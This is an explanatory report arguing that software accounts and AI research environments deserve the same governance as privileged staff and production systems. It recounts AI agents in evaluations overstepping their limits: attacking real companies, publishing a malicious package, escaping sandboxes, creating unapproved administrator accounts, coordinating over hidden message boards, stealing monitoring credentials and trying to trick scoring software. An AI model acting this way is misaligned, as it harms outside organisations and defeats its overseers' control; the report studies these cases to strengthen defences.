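# Governing service accounts and AI research environments as strictly as production systems and privileged staff

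## Service accounts, privileged users and research environments defined

Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that controls who may sign in to a system and what they may do there. Its best-known tools are passwords, fingerprint readers and single sign-on, all designed for people, but most identities in large organisations now belong to software and machines. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million such identities in businesses, which found 144 of them for every human identity.

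AI agents add to that number. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or an API (application programming interface, the set of requests a program accepts from other programs). AI developers run agents inside their own research systems, often long before the public can use the model. Organisations commonly monitor their production systems and human administrators closely, and apply looser rules to test systems and software accounts. An agent in a research system falls under both sets of looser rules, because it runs outside production and acts through a software account.

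### How software signs in

A service account is an account that software, rather than a person, uses to sign in to other systems. *Service Account* (KB User's Guide, 2026), a University of Wisconsin help page, gives the usual reason for having one, which is to let an outside application read from a system without depending on one employee's personal account. US federal agencies use the term "non-person entity", which *Preventing Unauthorized Usage of Non-Person Entities (NPEs)* (Reilly, 2022) treats as the government's name for much the same thing. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a definition of "user" that covers system processes as well as individuals.

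Suppose a company copies its customer database to a storage service at two o'clock every morning. An administrator creates a service account for the job and allows it only to read the database and write to one storage folder. The administrator also creates a credential, a long random string, and saves it where the backup program can find it. At two o'clock a scheduler starts the program, which sends the string to the database. The database matches the string to the account (authentication), checks what the account may do (authorisation) and allows the read. The program signs in to the storage service in the same way, writes the copy and stops. The database and the storage service both log the name of the service account.

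The backup account signs in automatically, so nobody can confirm the sign-in on a phone, as an employee might have to. Its permissions stay in force all day, although the backup job needs them for perhaps half an hour. Security staff call this standing privilege. Anyone who copies the account's credential string can read the whole customer database at any hour, and the log will show only that the backup account read it.

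The string in this example is an API key, a secret that a program sends with its requests and that the receiving system accepts from anyone who holds it. Some alternatives are valid for a shorter time. Token Security's *Service Account*, a vendor's glossary entry, mentions batch jobs that obtain tokens through OAuth, a standard under which one system issues a token with limited permissions and other systems accept it.

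A workload identity removes the need for a stored secret. The platform running the backup program checks properties of the process and then issues it a short-lived certificate or token. The best-known framework is SPIFFE, with its companion software SPIRE. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. Otsuka and colleagues caution that such a certificate proves that a trusted process is running, but not what the process will do next. This hardly matters for a backup program, because its code does the same thing every night.

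"Non-human identity" is the umbrella term for all of these: service accounts, API keys, workload identities and the identities of agents.

### What discipline means for a privileged user

A privileged user is a person whose account can change systems, permissions or security settings. Open Exam Prep's *Privileged Access, Service Accounts, AI Bots, and Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study guide, gives examples that include creating users, changing firewall rules, deleting backups and altering audit logs. Practice varies, but an organisation that manages such people carefully will have most of the following in place:

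- approval on joining: someone other than the new administrator agrees to each permission before the account goes live;
- change on moving: when the person takes another post, the organisation withdraws the old permissions as well as adding new ones;
- removal on leaving: the organisation closes the account and replaces any credential the person knew;
- strong authentication, for instance a password together with a hardware key;
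- periodic access review, in which someone accountable checks whether the person should keep each permission;
- separation of duties, so that nobody can both request and approve a sensitive change;
- session logging, under a name that belongs to one person only;
- a named manager, who answers for the person's work and can explain why they have the access.

Several of these controls depend on events such as changing department or resigning. The backup job does neither, so nothing prompts anyone to withdraw its permissions, and it has no manager unless someone records one. Open Exam Prep asks for an owner, a documented purpose, limited permissions, protected credentials and review, which are roughly the same controls adapted for software. SCIM, an existing standard for managing identities across many systems, automates their creation, updating and removal. Booth and colleagues suggest that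 it could do the same for agents, though it handles neither authentication nor authorisation.

AI developers know these controls too. *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, an earlier Maginative article, reports that OpenAI gave its researchers access that expired after a set time and required several people to approve infrastructure changes.

### From development to production, and from training to release

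Software companies usually keep several copies of a system. Programmers write and try out changes in the development environment. The test environment is for checking whether the changes work, and staging is a close copy of the live system for a final trial before release. Production is the live system that serves customers. The other three are non-production environments.

An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, gives two reasons to guard production. A careless change can cause downtime or lost data, and an attacker can get in through a developer's compromised device. The article also concedes that some faults appear only in production, which gives engineers a reason to make their test systems as lifelike as they can. Sometimes the easiest way to do so is to connect those systems to real services or real data.

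The stages of AI development only partly match these. A training run adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a common part of training, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. Many of the tasks require tools, so the model is already acting as an agent, running commands and opening files, while its developers are still shaping how it behaves.

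An evaluation measures what a model can do, and an evaluation sandbox is the isolated computing environment where the test runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses. The company uses them in both training and evaluation. According to its technical report on the same incident, each run had its own container, which could offer a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. Engineers set the network boundary separately from the container and made it stricter for some workloads than for others.

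In the identity standards, a "workload" is a running program. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that in an AI laboratory the word covers any job a researcher starts, whether to train a model, evaluate one or process data. One job may start a large number of agents.

In internal deployment, the developer's own employees use the model for practical work. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety policy, says that staff at this stage can connect a model to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. External deployment makes the model available to other people and organisations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the same division and groups training and evaluation together as "research". Here, "research environment" means the systems that support training and evaluation. Internal deployment is closer to production, but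 it has a small set of users, and outsiders may never see the model.

### Which safeguards may be missing

In research a model may run without several of the protections that surround it after release. OpenAI names these:

- classifiers, which detect dangerous requests and block them before they reach the model;
- the production system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model, among other things, to stay within bounds;
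- automatic review, in which another model examines any action that needs elevated permissions before it goes ahead;
- some of the safety training that a released model has received.

Developers often leave protections out on purpose. A model that refuses to attempt a hacking task gets a low score whatever its real ability, so the developer learns little about what the model could do if misused. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that researchers often evaluate "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public version. During a training run, protections are also missing because the developer has not yet finished making the model behave well.

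In preliminary experiments with a hacking evaluation, OpenAI replaced the lightweight prompts it gives research models with the system prompt and supporting software of Codex, its coding product. This could reduce the models' propensity to break into systems outside the task to less than one per cent of the baseline. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored its models' reasoning in every training run and every other use that involved tools. The company now requires such monitoring for training and evaluation with tools once a model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models.

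Almost all of this detail comes from one company, and other developers may arrange things differently. But any developer that wants to measure what a model can do has the same reason to switch protections off, so the general point probably applies to them too. With fewer safeguards in the model and around it, more depends on the sandbox, the network and the permissions attached to each credential. OpenAI draws the same conclusion for its research stage, where it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave.

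### How an agent obtains access

Suppose the company in the earlier example replaces its backup program with an agent and asks it to make sure the backups are sound. The agent might read the database, compare old copies, repair a broken script or look for more storage. Because nobody can list its actions in advance, it is much harder to apply least privilege, the rule that an identity should have only the permissions its present task requires. Booth and colleagues pose this difficulty as an open question. Whatever the agent does, it needs to sign in, which it can do in one of three ways.

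An agent may have its own identity. The administrator registers the agent, gives it a credential that nothing else uses and assigns it permissions. The logs then show which agent acted.

An agent may act on a person's delegated authority. For example, an employee authorises the agent to work on her behalf, and it receives a token that can name both of them. Otsuka and colleagues add that if the agent hands part of the task to another agent, the permissions must narrow at each step. A careless alternative is to let the agent use the employee's own login. The logs then attribute its actions to her, whether or not she knew what it was doing.

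An agent may instead use a shared service account, which gives several agents and programs the same credential. This is the easiest option to set up, but the logs don't show which agent or program took an action. Many of OpenAI's research workloads signed in to an internal store of software packages this way until July 2026. That month, OpenAI reports, agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

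Shared credentials seem to be common. Otsuka and colleagues quote figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them inherit human credentials. These figures are second-hand, so they are best used as a rough guide. Which arrangement suits an agent depends partly on whether it is more like software or an employee, and security specialists disagree about that.

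### The claim to be tested

This report examines the thesis that organisations should govern the accounts that software uses, and the environments where AI developers train and test models, as strictly as they govern privileged staff and production systems.

This position combines a claim about identities with a claim about environments. The claim about identities has many supporters, including some vendors. Okta, which sells identity software, makes the claim in the title of *Why AI agents must be treated as privileged users*. NIST's work also concerns identities rather than environments. The use cases that Booth and colleagues propose cover office work, security analysis and software development, but not the training or testing of models. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's project page, *Software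 and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more, so practical guidance is still some way off.

Less official writing supports the claim about research environments. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers who run security tests on agents to isolate the agents from production, give them dedicated credentials and log what they do. OpenAI has raised the security standards for its research environments and reports that this brought great cost and delay to its research. Anyone arguing that research environments should be governed as strictly as production systems has to account for that cost and delay.

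Either claim could hold without the other. The backup job runs in production, and its account may need the controls applied to an administrator even if the company's test laboratory contains only invented data and can safely stay informal. A model in a sealed sandbox may hold no credentials, so an access review would have nothing to examine and security would depend entirely on the isolation.

Both claims concern what security specialists call effective access, meaning everything an identity can reach, directly or through other systems and credentials it can obtain. Effective access depends on both the permissions an administrator grants and what the environment makes reachable with them. An agent with its own limited identity can still escape its environment through a flaw in a service it is allowed to use. If all the agents in a well-sealed environment share one key, the damage may stay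 inside, but investigators will struggle to establish which agent caused it.

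## Why test systems and software accounts are rated low-risk, and where the reasoning fails

Security staff cannot watch every system equally closely, so they rate systems by risk and give most of their attention to those with the highest ratings. Test environments usually come out near the bottom, and so do the accounts that software uses inside them. The usual argument for this has four premises:

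1. The environment holds nothing valuable.
2. It reaches nothing valuable.
3. Software does only what its programmers coded it to do.
4. The arrangement is temporary.

Each of these four premises can be true. A database of invented customers holds nothing worth stealing. A computer with no network connection and no saved passwords can't reach other systems. The nightly backup program in the earlier example runs the same code every time, so anyone who reads the code knows what it will do. A test server that a script deletes every evening is temporary. Where all four premises hold, an intruder would gain little and a fault would do little damage, so it makes sense to put the effort elsewhere.

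The premises also depend on one another. It hardly matters that a system holds no sensitive data if an intruder can use it to reach one that does. And if a temporary arrangement becomes permanent, the other premises go out of date, because whoever checked them probably did so when the system was new.

### Stored data and effective access

A common error is to check what data a system stores but assume, without checking, that an intruder could not use the system to reach others. Someone lists the company's systems, asks what data each one stores, and gives the highest ratings to those with customer records or trade secrets. This habit comes from earlier data governance. According to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the field developed around records that had an owner, a location and a lifecycle. Rating by stored data gives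 a fair idea of what a thief could copy from a system, but not of where the thief could go next.

Suppose a company builds a test copy of its billing system and fills it with invented customers. To check that invoices go out correctly, the programmers give the test system a credential for the company's email service. A hurried email administrator grants the credential the broadest permission available, which also allows it to read every mailbox. The test system would get a low rating based on the data it stores, but it should have the same rating as the email service because of what it can access.

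To rate a system by effective access, a reviewer first lists the credentials stored on it and the network addresses it can connect to. The reviewer then adds whatever each of those gives access to, including any credentials an intruder would find there, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The system's rating should be close to that of the most valuable item on the list, with some allowance for steps that would be hard to carry out. This takes much longer than an inventory of data. The result goes out of date whenever anybody changes a permission along the route, which probably helps explain why organisations prefer the inventory.

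Even a single web link can give more access than its stated purpose requires. In September 2023, Microsoft (2023) reported that an employee contributing to open-source AI models had posted a link to a file store in a public code repository. The link contained an access token for an internal storage account, and the company described the token as overly permissive. The employee wanted only to share some files, but the token allowed more than that.

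### Why software accounts lose their owners

When a company hires someone, the personnel department creates a record and the IT department opens a matching account. When the person leaves, the company closes the record and should close the account too. Software accounts usually begin outside this process. A programmer who needs a script to read a database creates an account for it herself, and the personnel department has no record of it. The script keeps running if she changes teams. If she resigns, the company closes her account but leaves the script's account open, because no personnel record triggers its closure.

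Years later, an administrator may find the account and not know what depends on it. Deleting it could break something customers use, while leaving it causes no visible problem, so it tends to stay. This is especially common in test environments because teams often abandon trials without formally ending them, which leaves no obvious time to clean up.

"Temporary" describes what the person who set up the arrangement intended, and once that person leaves, nobody is left to end it. A low risk rating makes this worse because reviewers check the forgotten account less often, so it survives longer.

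### A test tenant at Microsoft

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that attackers had got into an account in an old tenant it had used for testing, and had gone on to read some of the company's corporate email (Microsoft, 2024). A tenant is one organisation's separate area within a shared cloud service, with its own accounts and settings. The operation began in late November 2023. Microsoft calls the attackers Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments identify them as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

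A fuller account, which Microsoft (2024) published on 25 January, sets out the steps:

1. The attackers tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts. They kept the number of attempts low to avoid triggering a lockout, and routed their traffic through ordinary home internet connections. One account in the test tenant had no multifactor authentication, and a guessed password was enough to open it.
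2. From that account they found and took over an old test application registered under OAuth, the token standard described earlier. The application had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. They created more applications of their own, and a new user account in the corporate environment to approve them.
4. They used the old test application to grant the new ones a role that opens mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.
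5. They signed in to Exchange Online as those applications and went after corporate mailboxes.

Microsoft does not describe what the test tenant contained, and the first premise may well have been true of it. The second premise failed at the test application. The fourth had failed some time before, since Microsoft describes both the tenant and the application as "legacy". As for the third, the application may have run exactly as its programmers wrote it, but that gave no protection because the attackers could use its permissions for their own purposes.

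Microsoft says that if the same team set up the tenant today, company policy would require multifactor authentication. This would have made the first step of the attack much harder, but anyone who got in another way could still have used the application's access to the corporate environment. The company's advice to other organisations addresses the cause more directly. It recommends auditing the privileges of every identity and looking most closely at those that belong to an unknown identity, remain attached to one no longer in use, or do not fit their purpose.

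The description of the attack leaves out why a test application had such access and who was responsible for it. The Stack, a technology news site, complained that Microsoft's first post gave little detail on how the attackers moved on from the test account. The case clearly shows that attackers can get from a test system to corporate email, but it is weaker evidence on ownership, because the facts fit both an application that nobody owned and one whose owner knew about the access and thought it harmless.

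### A signing key and a debugging environment

The Midnight Blizzard attackers also got into some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private body that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government. The review mentions that case only in passing and mainly covers an earlier intrusion by Storm-0558, a different group that investigators link to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

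The attackers did this by forging tokens. When a person signs in to Microsoft's email, the identity system issues a token and signs it with a secret key, and the email service accepts the token if the signature is valid. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these signing keys. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it was still valid two years later. The key was meant to sign tokens for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens, it also worked for company and government accounts. The attackers could therefore use it to get into essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

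How the group got the key is still unknown. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) offered an explanation, which the Board sets out in detail. The consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory when it failed. A timing fault let the key end up in the dump. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account in 2021 that had access to this environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft itself but called this the most probable route.

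On that version of events, the first premise clearly fails, because a very valuable key had moved from a closely guarded production system into a debugging environment where nobody knew they had it. But Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November 2023 and corrected its public post only in March 2024. In the correction, its leading hypothesis was still that the key left the signing environment through operational errors and that the attackers used the engineer's account to reach it in a debugging environment. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft was still investigating 46 hypotheses about the theft. The Board concluded that the company did not know how or when the key was stolen.

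The case therefore does not prove that a debugging environment leaked the key. But Microsoft acknowledged in its correction that its standard debugging process had not previously prohibited staff from moving crash dumps out of the signing environment. Anyone who assumed that the debugging environment held no production secrets when rating its risk had no rule to guarantee it. The key also outlasted its planned retirement by more than two years, so credentials meant to be temporary can persist in production as well as in testing.

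### Evaluations that reached real companies

The intruders in both Microsoft cases were people, but in 2026 AI models broke into real organisations' systems from inside tests. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking evaluations of its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation, with three organisations affected in total.

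All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises. In these, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. The instructions told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. In fact the machines were connected to the internet, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed. The three incidents went as follows:

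- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told the fictional company's staff to install a certain Python package. No such package existed, so the model wrote a malicious one and published it under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from there to go further into that company's infrastructure.
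- An internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The first premise was true by the usual measure, because everything in the exercises was invented and the evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. A reviewer would have found that Anthropic had very little to lose. But the machines could reach the internet, where some companies had weak passwords and pages that required no sign-in, so the models could effectively access those companies' systems too. The harm fell on outsiders, and a rating that counts only the owner's data and systems misses that harm.

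The fourth premise was also true. Each affected run was temporary, lasting between 10 and 34 hours of active work, but that was long enough to do the damage.

The word "test" described what the people involved intended, but nobody had checked whether the network settings, which determined what the models could reach, matched that intention. *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a TechRadar article by a threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout, calls this a problem that security staff have met for decades. An administrator writes a firewall rule to block one route but overlooks a connection that provides another.

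In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Since April it had been running a company-wide security drive that had, among other things, reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. "What this work missed was evaluations," the company writes, especially outside evaluations. Anthropic does not blame a formal risk rating for this gap, but it is what one would expect if the effort had gone first to the systems that held something valuable.

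The incidents were rare. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of those were runs of the same exercise. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed, but it found nothing else as serious in a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported after an initial scan that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, seems right that two disclosures within nine days do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. However, developers run these evaluations many thousands of times, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

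### What agents change

Ordinary software often has permissions it never uses. If the backup program's account could also read the payroll database, nothing would happen for years, because the program has no code that reads payroll data. The excess access would be dangerous only if someone stole the credential and went looking, as the Midnight Blizzard attackers did when they found the old test application. Because software is predictable, many failures of the second premise have gone unnoticed.

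An agent can search for workarounds itself. Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to publish its package, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It looked for a free phone service and found none, then tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, without success. Finally, it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. Nobody had programmed any of these steps, and a reviewer could not have predicted them from the task description.

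An agent's past behaviour is only a limited guide to what it will do next. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, but its later assessment withdrew much of this explanation. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly. This view is based partly on experiments in which staff restarted a model from some point in the original transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence it saw. The research model had stopped its attack in the real incident, but in most of the reruns it carried on. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Similar hints that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

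The same model in the same position may do different things, and a detail of the environment can change the odds. Testing can estimate those odds but not remove the uncertainty. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. It also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

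Ordinary software is not fully predictable either, since it has bugs, and an agent's goal can be predictable. Anthropic found that the models never went beyond trying to solve the exercise they had been given. But the routes they took were unpredictable, and the route matters more for a risk rating because it determines which systems the agent touches. A reviewer cannot list the routes in advance and has to assume that the agent may use anything within reach that would help with the task.

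### When a low rating is justified

The argument for a low rating still holds where its premises are true. Suppose an evaluation sandbox contains only invented data, stores no credentials, has no connection to other systems and is deleted after each run. Even a reckless agent could reach nothing outside it and could damage only things that nobody needs. Requiring approvals inside it would slow the research without protecting anything.

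Anthropic's evidence supports this defence. The company believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also reviewed recent evaluations run in its own sandbox software and reported that no model had broken through the sandbox boundary to outside resources. It said that models had exploited various configuration errors, but that none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. On this view, the low rating was sound for isolated environments, and the mistake was applying it to one that was not isolated.

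The defence works only if somebody has checked that the environment is isolated. In the capture-the-flag exercises, two companies each assumed that it was. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation, to allow no connection except to the model itself, and to keep the key for that connection outside the sandbox. Evaluators should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin. An organisation that carries out these demanding checks on the boundary can be more relaxed about what happens inside the sandbox.

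Some evaluations cannot meet the condition. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. An environment designed to reach the whole internet does not qualify for a low rating, however little it stores.

How well a sandbox isolates also depends on what runs inside it. A sandbox that securely contains a simple script may not contain a model that can discover unknown flaws in the sandbox's own software, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A rating that was right for last year's model can be wrong for this year's even if nobody has changed any settings, so the check has to be repeated for each more capable model.

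## The 2026 OpenAI research-environment incident as a test case

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an OpenAI research environment where, until a few days earlier, many workloads had shared one credential. They got out through a service OpenAI had provided for them. Agents had been misusing it since May, and OpenAI staff had noticed some of the misuse. The incident is therefore a practical test of what stricter controls on software accounts and research environments would have achieved.

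OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account. The company is frank about several mistakes, although any company has reasons to describe its own failure carefully. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view of what the agents did. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so their work cannot confirm OpenAI's account of its alerts and decisions. Hugging Face has published its own findings in two posts.

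### One credential for many workloads

Agents in training and evaluation often need software packages, and OpenAI did not want them to download these directly from the internet. It ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store, inside the research environment. Artifactory fetched packages from outside the environment, and the agents downloaded them from Artifactory. Some workloads could also use a filtered web service, but the sandboxes had no direct internet connection.

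Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design. OpenAI's list of key events calls it a reader credential, so it was presumably meant for downloading packages. In practice, agents could also save files in Artifactory, and the earliest such file OpenAI has confirmed dates from 20 April.

Artifactory was one of the most important systems in the research environment in terms of effective access, because a great many agents could connect to it and it could connect to the internet. A reviewer who rated it by the data it stored would probably have found copies of public software and given it a low rating.

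### From the first notes to the June alert

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to reach the documents through Artifactory. It failed, but accidentally left a file in Artifactory.

Four days later, an agent in another run lacked a file from a protein database. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own, and the store gradually became a message board. The shared credential already let the agents read and write the notes, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

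On 13 May, an agent that did have web access searched Hugging Face for the same protein file. It used a user token that somebody had exposed on the internet, which let it act as a particular Hugging Face user. The Reuters report *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, published in The Straits Times, adds that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found two hijacked user accounts that had sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers from that day on. He and others thought this looked like a search for weaknesses, but they found no evidence of a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he found.

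By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, helped by information from the message board. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI mentions no follow-up action in its report.

Agents next escalated their access on 26 June, during a run of ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They combined the shared credential with a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and obtained an administrator's credential. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts. They later gained the ability to run commands on the store itself.

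On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was scanning network ports, a common way to find machines to connect to. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

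OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that a port sweep may have seemed normal during an evaluation meant to elicit hacking. The responders also seem to have missed the two administrator accounts, since OpenAI reports finding evidence of an unauthorised account only in July. Comparing the store's list of administrators with the people authorised to manage it would have revealed both accounts.

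### The outage and the restart

The agents kept working in Artifactory until the volume of their activity made it unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

A rebuilt copy was running within about six hours of responders opening a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board or see its significance, although responders had identified it eight days before the store went offline.

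The repair addressed the flaw OpenAI had found, but shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt store. That afternoon they set up another message board. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of this activity had trained during the weeks when agents had the earlier board and unintended internet access.

That model was an unnamed research prototype OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them used the new board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

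Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so they could trick it. The agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face, which hosted material related to the evaluation.

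### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls still stopped one of them from connecting to the internet, so it went through Artifactory instead. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used a stranger's exposed credentials on another service to store data. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services, two of which the agents only read.

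On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. It confirmed that they gave write as well as read access and posted them on the message board. Any agent that read the board then had the same access, so credentials belonging to individual people had become shared.

Early the next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's production servers to expose its credentials. Other agents copied the method, and by the afternoon agents were running commands on production servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

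*Every credential was a read* (2026), by the identity security software vendor Delinea, divides what happened at Hugging Face into twelve steps. By its count, the agents read something already within their reach in ten of them, and in the other two they created new tokens from credentials they had read. The agents obtained 136 keys at once from one stored object. They used one of these, a key to Hugging Face's private network, to register their own devices 181 times.

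By 13 July, the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to one of them, but the change never went live. The harm to customers was small. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

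### What the connector credential opened

One of the 136 keys was a credential for a connector, an internal service that links users and programs to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines that run programs under common management. The two companies give different descriptions of the access this credential provided.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as Delinea quotes it, acknowledges that the company had misconfigured the connector. The same credential worked on many clusters and belonged to a group with unrestricted administrator rights. "One stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere," the company wrote. According to Delinea's summary, the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second and reached most of the others with the same configuration. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the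 technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the event at 22:43 UTC on 11 July.

OpenAI gives a narrower account, in which an agent used the connector credential at around midnight to list about 54 destinations and obtained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster. OpenAI also describes agents creating programs in two other clusters, one of them with high privileges, but does not attribute this to the connector credential.

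Part of the difference may be that Hugging Face describes what the credential permitted, while OpenAI describes what it could confirm an agent doing. An administrator has administrator rights even if they only look around. This does not explain why Hugging Face counts most of the affected clusters as reached and OpenAI counts only one. Hugging Face's account is probably more reliable here, because the company has the clusters' records and knows how it configured them. Its account is also more useful for rating risk by effective access.

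### The July alert and the 22 administrator accounts

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 13 July, they had used another unknown flaw to steal the key Artifactory used to sign its administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found the stolen key in a part of the store that anyone could read without signing in, and used it to make themselves administrators again.

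OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day about unusual identity-related calls by roles attached to Artifactory. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI does not say how long most of the accounts had existed. No person had approved any of the accounts, a step that a human administrator's account would go through.

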